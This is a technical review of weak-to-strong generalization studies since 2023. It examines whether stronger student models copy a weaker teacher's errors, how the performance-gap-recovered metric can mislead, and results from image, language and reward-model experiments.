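# Where weak-to-strong generalization fails or misleads: the studies since 2023

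## Weak-to-strong generalization and the copying of a teacher's errors

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns from the answers of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, based on experiments at OpenAI. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and using training to reinforce the ones they rate highly. This works while people can tell good output from bad, but they may no longer be able to if a future model writes a million lines of intricate code. Burns and colleagues wanted to study this problem but had no such model to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable future model.

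In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Finetuning, a much shorter round of training, then fits it to a particular task. The hope behind weak-to-strong generalization is that a large model has already learned most of what the task needs during pretraining, so a weak supervisor only has to bring the skill out. But the large model might also copy the supervisor's mistakes.

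### The experiment and its score

For a task such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, researchers split the labeled examples in half and finetune a small model, the teacher, on the first half with the true labels. The teacher's predictions on the second half, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. These can be soft labels, which are probabilities, or hard labels, which record only the choice. The researchers then finetune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels, and another copy of the large pretrained model on true labels to get the ceiling. They score all three models on the same test, using the true labels as the answer key.

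The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 that it matched the ceiling.

Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no items. The teacher gets 70 right, the ceiling model 90 and the student 80, so PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. Two quite different students could both get 80 right and have this PGR.

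| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's 30 errors repeated | 20 | 10 |
| New errors | 0 | 10 |
| Items right | 80 | 80 |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Items on which student and teacher agree | 90 | 70 |

Student A repeats twice as many of the teacher's errors as Student B, but PGR does not reflect the difference. Not every repeated error is copied, since some items are hard and the ceiling misses them too. An error counts as copied here only if the student gives the teacher's wrong answer on an item that the ceiling gets right. If the ceiling's 10 errors all fall among the teacher's 30, Student A has copied at least 10 errors and Student B may have copied none.

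Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made this kind of item-by-item count in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 15 language tasks and 12 pairings of small and mid-sized open models. Average accuracy was about 79% for the teachers, 83% for the students and 86% for the ceilings, giving a PGR of a little under 0.5. On items that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. If each item has two possible answers, as in the original versions of these tasks, the students gave the teacher's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. On items that the teacher got right and the ceiling got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, so the ceiling is a standard of comparison rather than a true maximum. Both figures probably reflect some luck, since any two training runs may give different answers on borderline items. Still, the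 count provides far more information about copying than the PGR does.

A student can therefore fail in two ways, and each needs its own evidence. It can improve little or not at all on its teacher, which a low PGR will show. It can also reach a respectable PGR while repeating a block of the teacher's errors, perhaps in the teacher's blind spot (the items the teacher is unsure about or gets wrong), where a supervisor is least likely to notice them.

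### Why a student might copy, and why it might not

One reason to expect a student to copy its teacher's errors is that training reduces a loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the student's predictions and the weak labels. A student that reproduces its teacher exactly, mistakes included, fits those labels best. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

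Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a small example of a student that copies its teacher's errors. The teacher is a pair of crude rules for sorting texts by sentiment: "incredible" means positive, and "horrible" means negative. A student that registers only which words occur can match every weak label, including the wrong ones, by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rules. It represents a complaint about "an incredible waste of money", which the rules label positive, much like other complaints that the rules labeled correctly, so it cannot easily fit the wrong label without also getting those complaints wrong.

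One general explanation is that a student corrects its teacher when fitting the teacher's mistakes would cause it to make errors elsewhere. The proof requires that mislabeled items have enough correctly labeled neighbors and that the student treat most neighbors alike. Neither condition depends on the teacher alone, so the same mistake can be easy for one student to learn and hard for another.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show exactly how a student's error depends on its teacher's when the student's predictions are a linear function of the labels it receives. Such a student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students of different quality. In one constructed pair of cases, both teachers have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6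 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the teacher's large errors.

Whether a student copies its teacher's errors also depends on the amount of data and training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a student that has exactly its teacher's capacity but cannot reproduce the teacher because it has a limited number of examples. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied small neural networks on artificial data. They proved that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost no test error while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. When they kept training until the student fitted all of those labels, its test error rose back to near the teacher's.

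### The misfit inequality

Disagreement with the teacher is what a student needs in order to improve, and there is a theorem that ties the two together. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions the misfit. In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, plus a remainder. Write d(f, g) for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, with s for the student, w for the teacher and t for the truth:

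d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w) + ε

The remainder ε is zero under these assumptions:

- The predictions are real numbers and the loss is squared error.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, so that any blend of two of them is available as well. This holds if finetuning adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
- One of those functions is the true task.
- Training finds the function in the set that fits the teacher best over the whole distribution of data, and not merely on a sample.

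The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher, and the truth is in the same set, so the angle at the student is at least a right angle and a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies. If the student can only approximate the truth, or is trained on only a finite sample, ε is positive, but it shrinks as the approximation improves and the sample grows.

The 100-item test shows how large the remainder can be. On yes-or-no items, the student's errors equal the teacher's errors, minus the disagreements, plus twice the student's new errors. For Student A that is 30 − 10 + 0 = 20, and for Student B it is 30 − 30 + 20 = 20. Student B disagrees with the teacher three times as often but makes just as many errors as Student A, because a third of its disagreements are new errors. A large misfit is therefore a good sign only when something else keeps new errors rare.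 The inequality also doesn't measure copying, since Student A satisfies it with no remainder yet repeats two thirds of the teacher's errors.

Later work has loosened the assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification and cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities, but their student has to minimize its divergence from the teacher in the reverse of the usual direction. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer need a convex set, or one that contains the true task. They average over the randomness in training both models and give a formula for the remainder, which is a product of the student's distance from the truth and its distance from the average of the teachers that could have produced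 it. Their result is more general, but the remainder can still exceed the misfit, in which case the inequality does not guarantee a gain.

### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on chess puzzles, 22 language datasets turned into two-way choices, and reward modeling. A reward model learns to score responses by training on pairs in which a person has marked one response as preferred. Developers then train an assistant to produce responses that score well.

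On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap from the smallest teachers, but more than 40% in some pairs of similar size. Results were poor in reward modeling, where students usually recovered around 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in compute. This problem remains unsolved, and it matters because the reward model is the part of the process that carries human preferences into the assistant.

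Did the students copy? To some extent, clearly. Overall agreement between student and teacher was high, often noticeably higher than the teacher's own accuracy, and agreement above that level has to include shared errors. If a teacher is right on 70 items and the student agrees with it on 90, at least 20 of the agreements are on wrong answers. (The reverse inference fails: Student B agrees on only 70 and still repeats 10 errors.)

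On items that the teacher got wrong, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher less often than smaller ones did, although larger models have more capacity to imitate. They show this as a curve and give no percentage in their discussion. They suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. This may well be right, but the curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a two-way choice, agreeing with a wrong label is the same as being wrong. The trend therefore also means that larger students were more accurate on those items. Separating less copying from more ability would require counting, for each student, only the items that the same model gets right when finetuned on correct labels.

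Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying, because they suggest that students learned the task first and the teacher's errors later. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell, well before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping when accuracy was highest, a point that can be identified only with the true labels, typically added about 5 percentage points of PGR. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with the end of training.

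To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions when they differ from the weak labels. The full loss is a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own hard prediction

The term's weight, α, rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the teacher fell, mainly on items where the teacher was wrong. The term did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and helped little on some datasets. It also relies on prior information, because the cutoff for a hard prediction moves so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits tasks with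 two evenly balanced answers. It rewards confidence in a mistaken disagreement with the teacher as much as in a justified one, which is relevant to the later trials on image models.

The most telling experiments are in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues replaced the natural errors of small models with simulated ones. In one, the teachers were simple classifiers that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce them exactly, and it improved on them very little. When the weak labels had the same accuracy but random errors, the student did much better than its labels. When the errors followed a simple pattern, with the wrong labels on the longest prompts, students overfitted to them much faster than to a real teacher's mistakes.

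In the extreme case, every prompt included a sentence stating the teacher's verdict, so the student could copy the teacher just by repeating it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

No real supervisor writes its answer into the question. But models pretrained on enormous amounts of human text may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the errors, whereas the student models in the 2023 experiments had not learned in pretraining to predict a small language model's answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that imitation may therefore be a smaller problem in their experiments than it will be with human supervisors, and that their scores may be too high as a result.

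## Gains over the teacher in image models and open language models

Two months after OpenAI published its results, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried weak-to-strong training on image classifiers in *Vision Superalignment*. Students trained on the teacher's labels alone beat the teacher but stayed below the ceiling. Some students passed the ceiling when they had the true labels as well, and the abstract's claim that the method beats "fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets" holds only for them.

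### With and without true labels

In most of these experiments, the student learned from both true labels and the teacher's predictions. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predicted probabilities. Developers normally use distillation to compress a large model into a small one, but here the small model was the teacher. Even a weak teacher can provide information that a true label lacks, because its probabilities indicate which categories look alike.

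The gains over true labels alone were modest. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, the accuracy of ViT-B, a large pretrained model, rose from 83.53% to 83.86%. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, students gained between 0.55 and 2.06 percentage points across eleven pairs of models. On tasks with only a few examples of each new category, the gains were 0.30 to 1.38 points. When Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, students gained nothing on the ten-category CIFAR-10 and less than a point on CIFAR-100. These results provide little evidence about supervising a model that people cannot check, since anyone with a true label for every image could train the strong model directly.

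The experiments with the teacher's labels alone are the ones comparable to OpenAI's. PGR is easy to calculate from the accuracies:

| Teacher → student | Images | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → ViT-B | ImageNet | 80.36 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 0.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 0.58 |
| MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 0.72 |
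| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 72.40 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 0.81 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 74.44 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 0.84 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | 72.40 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 0.89 |

These scores are high, well above those OpenAI found in reward modeling. On CIFAR-100, the scores fall steadily from 0.89 to 0.58 as the gap between teacher and ceiling widens from 5 points to 14.

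There are two reasons to discount these gains somewhat. The CIFAR-100 students started from scratch, so their gains must come from something other than a teacher bringing out pretrained knowledge, such as a larger network smoothing over a smaller one's mistakes. Guo and colleagues also do not describe splitting the training images between teacher and student. If the teacher labeled the same images it had trained on, the labels the student learned from were probably more accurate than the teacher's test score suggests.

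### A weak teacher that did harm

ResNet50 scored 80.43% on CIFAR-100 when trained on true labels alone. When Guo and colleagues added predictions from a weaker teacher, MobileNet-V2, by ordinary distillation, the score fell to 78.64%, even though the student still had the true label for every image. Four other distillation methods also lowered the score. Only the two losses that include the student's own predictions raised it, to 80.75% with OpenAI's confidence loss and 80.98% with Guo and colleagues' version.

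It is harder to say whether ResNet50 copied MobileNet-V2's errors. The same teacher slightly improved VGG13, from 75.26% to 75.39%, so the harm also depended on the student. Distillation also pulls the student's confidence toward the teacher's on images that the teacher gets right, which could lower accuracy without passing on any particular mistake. ResNet50's drop amounts to 179 more errors on 10,000 test images. Counting how many of its errors repeated MobileNet-V2's wrong answer would largely settle the question, but Guo and colleagues report only accuracy. Such a count would be much more informative here than on yes-or-no items, because two models seldom pick the same wrong category out of 99 by chance, though both might mistake a maple for an oak.

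### The adaptive confidence loss

Guo and colleagues wanted the student to follow the teacher on some images and its own judgment on others. Their adaptive confidence loss keeps OpenAI's formula but replaces α, the weight on the student's own hard prediction, with a weight β that varies from image to image:

β = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Here A and B are cross-entropies that measure the mismatch between the student's probabilities and, respectively, its own hard prediction and the teacher's hard label. If the student gives probability p to its own top choice and r to the teacher's choice, then A = −log p, B = −log r, and the formula simplifies to β = r / (p + r).

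This does the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intended. Since p is never smaller than r, β never exceeds 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when the student gives the teacher's answer the same probability as its own. If the student gives its own answer 90% and the teacher's 5%, β is about 0.05, and the teacher's label gets about 95% of the weight. The student's prediction therefore counts least when it disagrees most confidently with the teacher. Guo and colleagues' measurements fit this reading, since the share of images with β at 0.5 grew during training as the student came to agree with the teacher. Their released code may differ from the printed formula, but as printed, the loss mostly makes the student more confident where the two models already agree.

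The adaptive confidence loss had a small advantage. When trained only on the teacher's labels, ViT-B reached 82.32% on ImageNet with ordinary distillation, 82.38% with OpenAI's confidence loss and 82.51% with the adaptive version. When MobileNet-V2 taught ResNet50, the figures were 73.32%, 74.48% and 74.67%.

### Students that fall below their teacher

Both losses did worse when the student was CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images to match pictures with text. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used smaller image classifiers as teachers and tested six kinds of picture, from photographs to quick doodles, each with 345 categories. The teacher labeled images it had not trained on. Li and colleagues finetuned CLIP in two standard ways, training a linear layer on its image features or adjusting the text prompt it compares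 images with, and tried four losses with each.

In 22 of the 48 combinations, the student was less accurate than its teacher. Hard labels did worst, failing in 10 of 12 combinations. Ordinary distillation, which uses soft labels, failed in only two, both on photographs, where the teacher was already within a quarter of a point of the ceiling. This may be because soft labels give the student information about the teacher's uncertainty that hard labels remove.

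OpenAI's confidence loss failed in 7 of 12 cases, some of them badly. On infographics, the student with a linear layer scored 18.37%, compared with 31.71% for the teacher and 50.84% for the ceiling. The student evidently lost more correct answers than it gained by disagreeing with the teacher, which is the reverse of error copying. Guo and colleagues' adaptive loss failed in 3 of 12 cases. On average it did about as well as ordinary distillation, as one would expect of a loss that gives the student's own predictions little weight when they differ from the teacher's.

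Li and colleagues had better results with a simpler method. They gave each category one vector, called a prototype, which started as CLIP's representation of the words "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. Training on the weak labels adjusted only these prototypes, and the student then assigned each image to the nearest one. This student beat the teacher on all six kinds of picture and reached 46.14% on infographics, a PGR of about 0.75. Li and colleagues say that the usual methods overfit to the weak teacher, because the student's accuracy on new images ended up close to the teacher's. That could mean that the student copied the teacher, but it would also happen if the student made different errors at the same rate. They also do not report CLIP's accuracy with its starting prototypes, so readers cannot tell how much the teacher's labels contributed to the final score.

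### A replication with open language models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated OpenAI's language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters, as the student. It tried 25 datasets and excluded four on which all three models were almost perfect. The student beat the teacher on each of the other 21, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. EleutherAI decided when to stop training the student by checking its agreement with weak labels on separate data, so the gains did not depend on seeing the true answers. These results are the best evidence that the basic effect is real and does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

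Attempts to increase the gain mostly came to nothing:

- **Changed losses.** OpenAI's confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The other two were no better than plain training: one rewarded confidence without first turning the student's predictions into hard labels, and one skipped items on which the student was already confident.
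- **Relabeling.** If a student is more accurate than its teacher, its own predictions should make better training labels. EleutherAI had a fresh copy of Llama learn from the student's predictions, then repeated the step. Performance did not consistently improve.
- **Filtering.** EleutherAI trained simple classifiers, or probes, on Llama's internal activations and removed the roughly 10% of items on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the weak label. This did worse than keeping everything, as did training on the probes' predictions.

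EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If the student had been copying a block of mistakes that its own activations could expose, removing the most suspicious labels should have helped. It did not, perhaps because the teacher's errors were too scattered to do much damage, or because the filter removed too many hard items with correct labels. EleutherAI did not count how many of the teacher's errors the student repeated, so both explanations remain possible. The negative results may also not extend to larger students, for which OpenAI found the confidence loss far more useful.

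Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concludes that even if a model generalizes as its developers hope, they have to verify that it did. This requires more reliable labels than the ones the model was trained on. These experiments already had the true labels, but someone would have to produce them for a model that outperforms its human supervisors.

### Errors that follow a pattern

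OpenAI's simulations had shown that students readily learn errors that follow a pattern. In real data, a misleading cue can produce such a pattern. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to identify the animal by the background. It will then do well on most photographs and badly on the minority with an unusual background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the minority's share in the teacher's training data, L, differs from its share in the data that the teacher labels, U.

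Their theory covers linear models with squared error. In the simplest case, the student represents backgrounds in a way that has nothing in common with the teacher's, and it has plenty of data with weak labels. On a test set in which half the items come from the minority, and up to a common factor:

teacher's error = 1 + n + s(½ − L)²

student's error = 1 + s(U − L)²

Here n is the number of background features the teacher uses, and s measures how far apart the majority and minority lie in those features. If U equals L, the student's last term disappears and the student always gains. As U moves away from L, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can become a loss. With L at 0.4 and U at 0.1, the student does worse than its teacher whenever s exceeds 12.5n, however much data the student has.

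The student's error depends on whether the two datasets match, not on whether either is balanced, because a fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to. A student that cannot represent the teacher's background features learns the teacher's average answer across the backgrounds it sees. That average is most accurate when the student sees the same mix of backgrounds the teacher trained on.

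Liu and colleagues then tested ten pairs of pretrained image models on four image datasets: birds on land or water, faces in which age correlates with gender, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and objects in nine categories on typical backgrounds. The minority group made up at most 5% of each original training set. The researchers trained only the final layer of each model and tested on balanced data.

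When the teacher had trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the data it labeled increased the student's gain over the teacher for 36 of the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset. Raising the minority share to half reduced the gain for 32 of the 40 when the teacher had trained on the original, imbalanced data. Each comparison used the same teacher, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. A more balanced set of images therefore usually made students worse if a biased teacher labeled it. A plausible reason is that the teacher tended to get the added images wrong.

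As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose training the student as usual, keeping only the items on which it is most confident, and retraining it on the teacher's labels for those. The retraining uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Because this loss cannot exceed 1/q, a few labels that the student confidently rejects are less likely to dominate training than under ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

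Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% on faces to 12% on the nine-category set. For birds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms. When the teacher was biased and the images were balanced, the confident items came almost entirely from the majority group, and the teacher had labeled nearly all of them correctly. The method works partly by discarding minority images whose labels were likely to be wrong. Two differences may explain why filtering helped here but not in EleutherAI's experiments: the errors here were concentrated in one group, and Liu and colleagues discarded far more than a tenth of the data.

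Retraining doesn't require knowing which group each item belongs to, but it does require choosing q and how much data to keep. The only validation data that Liu and colleagues describe came from the balanced test pool. For the biased teacher, they also ruled out keeping more than 60% of the data, which required knowing that the teacher was biased. Someone with only a biased teacher's labels would have neither the balanced validation data nor that knowledge.

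### Unfamiliar data, and gains that cannot be checked

A teacher may also have to label data unlike anything it trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs, as the teacher to label photographs altered by one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost or noise. The student's PGR was about 0.74 on clean images, but it did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

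Some of these teachers were very inaccurate. In one set of runs, the teacher, AlexNet, classified only 4% of the images with impulse noise correctly. The student also scored about 4%, although the ceiling of 37% shows it was capable of much more. At least a third of the images were ones that the ceiling got right and the student got wrong, and the teacher must have got nearly all of those wrong too. This looks a lot like the student copying the teacher, although Jeon and colleagues do not report whether their wrong answers matched.

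Jeon and colleagues also tested Guo and colleagues' adaptive loss. Its PGR was about 0.66 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but averaged 0.02 on three sets of real images from new places or times: wildlife camera photographs, hospital tissue slides and satellite photographs. OpenAI's confidence loss fell similarly, from 0.68 to 0.03. Jeon and colleagues' own method, which combines several teachers and learns how much weight to give each during training, did better, reaching 0.16 with three teachers, but still left most of the gap.

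A high PGR on familiar data therefore does not show how the student will do on other data, and the theory gives little hope of detecting the difference without true labels. Li and Cai, whose linear analysis shows which of a teacher's errors a student inherits, construct two cases that have the same inputs, teacher and student and differ only in the true labels. The student's squared error is higher than the teacher's in one case (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Without true labels, a supervisor could not tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

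A modest number of true labels can show whether the student improved. In Li and Cai's model, detecting a change half as big takes about four times as many labels. The teacher's accuracy is a poor substitute for these labels, especially when its errors have structure. In a simulated group of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they followed a pattern. All of Li and Cai's experiments use artificial data, and they leave open how often real teachers behave this way.

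## Reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences

A reward model's mistakes can spread to other models, because developers use its scores to train them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge. A language model trained on such scores could learn to sound certain when it is wrong. Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. Developers had curated the training data of several newer reward models to remove a preference for long answers, and those models penalized correct answers for being long.

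However, some errors do little harm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified form of this training and showed that a wrong score hardly matters if the language model rarely produces the response being scored. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because it keeps the model from settling on that response instead of a better one. So the usual measure of a reward model's quality, its accuracy at picking the better of two responses, is an imperfect guide to how its scores affect the language model.

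OpenAI's student models also did worst on reward modeling in 2023, recovering only about a tenth of the gap. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, asked whether a student that learns to judge responses better than its teacher keeps that lead on preferences from a different source.

### Testing on unfamiliar preferences

Le and colleagues used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They divided each dataset's training examples between teacher and student in the usual way. The teacher and student were either Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) or Qwen models (1.7 billion and 8 billion). They tested each student on its own dataset and, with no further training, on the other two in the same category.

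A reward model gives each response a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the probability that response a is better than response b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

The student learned from the teacher's soft labels. Le and colleagues then compared student and teacher with three measures:

- **Weak-to-strong raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on.
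- **Absolute out-of-distribution gain** is the same difference on a dataset that neither has seen.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the original dataset.

Le and colleagues conclude that students can look successful on familiar data "while failing to transfer across preference datasets". Their results are more favorable than this suggests, at least when students are compared with their teachers. The table gives the student's lead over its teacher, in percentage points, after plain training on the weak labels.

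| Training dataset | Llama, same dataset | Llama, two new datasets | Qwen, same dataset | Qwen, two new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 1.46, 4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04, 0.17 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 4.59, 4.98 | 0.45 | 5.57, 5.15 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 5.79, 0.60 | −0.41 | 3.61, 1.37 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 1.97, 0.00 | 1.48 | 2.05, 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 2.65, 2.26 | 0.82 | 1.35, 1.85 |
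| RAIL | 1.03 | 2.44, 2.04 | −0.51 | 1.53, 1.72 |

On new datasets, the student beat its teacher in 22 of 24 cases, tied in one, and trailed by 0.04 points in the other. Some of the leads are small enough to be noise, but 19 exceed one point. On their own datasets, students beat their teachers in only 9 of 12 cases. The average lead was 1.2 points on their own datasets and 2.4 points on new ones, so students did not lose their advantage when the data changed.

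A student can outperform its teacher and still be inaccurate, because the teacher also does worse on new data. The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 chose the preferred response in only 52.96% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Its student scored 54.42%, a gain of 1.46 points, but is still too inaccurate to be a useful reward model.

### How much of the shortfall comes from weak labels

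The students do look bad against a ceiling, a strong model trained on true labels from the dataset being tested. On new datasets they scored 6.37 points below it on average, compared with 1.01 points on their own datasets.

The larger figure combines two problems: the student learned from a different dataset, and it learned from weak labels. Le and colleagues separate them by adding a strong model trained on true labels from the student's own dataset. This model fell 5.22 points short on new data, even though no teacher was involved. The student fell a further 1.15 points short:

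6.37 = 5.22 + 1.15

More than four fifths of the shortfall is therefore unrelated to weak labels. The datasets differ in many ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People made the comparisons in both of those datasets, whereas UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 ratings. Some apparent errors on a new dataset may be disagreements about which response is better.

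The weak labels lowered accuracy by a net 1.15 points, or about 18% of the total shortfall, and any harm from copying the teacher's errors is part of that effect. Weak labels sometimes helped, since in 9 of the 24 cases the student was more accurate than the same model trained on true labels. Copying could therefore have lowered accuracy by more than 1.15 points if other effects of the weak labels offset some of the loss. The results rule out copying as the main cause of the average shortfall, but they don't show how much copying there was, because Le and colleagues report accuracies and do not count which of the teacher's errors the students repeated.

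The best candidate for copying is the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. It scored 6.56 points below the model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels, the largest such difference in the experiment. Its teacher never labeled any Anthropic Helpful data, so the student could have copied errors only by learning some pattern from the HelpSteer3 labels. OpenAI's confidence loss, which makes it easier for a student to disagree with its teacher, raised accuracy from 54.42% to 61.02%, eliminating the difference. This is what one would expect if copying caused the difference, but the same loss lowered the Qwen student's accuracy on the same pair of datasets from 59.39% to 57.85%.

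Jeon and colleagues tested a different kind of change, in which the teacher labels preferences unlike those it trained on. Their teacher trained on comparisons about helpfulness and then labeled comparisons about harmlessness. The student was a language model that learned directly from these labels, with no separate reward model, and GPT-4o judged its responses. PGR was 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 reached with a teacher trained on harmlessness. However, the student of the helpfulness-trained teacher had three times as many examples, which may have hidden some of the damage from the mismatch.

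### Keeping the student close to its pretrained state

Le and colleagues suspect that training on a single dataset pulls the student's internal representations toward features peculiar to that dataset, and away from more general ones it acquired in pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student for moving away from it:

loss = mismatch with the weak labels + λ × distance from the frozen copy

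The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' last-layer activations over the words of both responses. The weight λ was 0.0001. ANCHOR added about 14% to training time in one representative run. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training.

With ANCHOR, students beat their teachers on new data in 23 of 24 cases, and their average lead rose from 2.4 points to 3.4. The students were more accurate than plainly trained ones in 17 or 18 of the 24 cases (the paper's two tables of results disagree in seven places). On their own datasets, the students never scored below their teachers, and ANCHOR raised their average lead from 1.2 points to 2.3.

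About 45% of the average improvement on new data came from a single case, Llama trained on HelpSteer3, which Le and colleagues also used to choose λ. They tried three values and the smallest did best, so a still weaker penalty might work better. They report that ANCHOR reduced the performance drop from weak labels on new data from 1.15 points to 0.23. This probably overstates how much ANCHOR reduces that drop, because the comparison is with a model trained on true labels without ANCHOR, and anchoring might have improved that model too.

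ANCHOR's clearest failure was the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, which scored 2.61 points below its teacher. Weak labels can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels also scored about a point below the teacher on that test.

Two other ways of restraining training did not consistently match ANCHOR. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the lead on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 points to 3.80, compared with 8.19 for ANCHOR. For Qwen, stopping early made results worse. Penalizing changes to Llama's weights, rather than to its activations, did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (a lead of 9.03 points against 7.93) but much worse on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19).

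Le and colleagues also froze the representations of the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to them, using HelpSteer3's true labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier scored 55.06% with the plain student's representations and 59.95% with the ANCHOR student's, so correct labels at this last step did not make up for whatever plain training had done to the representations. This suggests that the plain student's problem was partly a loss of useful features, which is different from copying particular wrong answers.

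Le and colleagues had the Llama reward models pick the best of four responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. After training on HelpSteer3, the plain student picked the top response 45.17% of the time and the ANCHOR student 48.86%, compared with 25% for guessing. Le and colleagues did not use any of these reward models to train a language model, so they did not test whether the reward models' errors would spread to one.

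### When the ceiling barely exceeds the teacher

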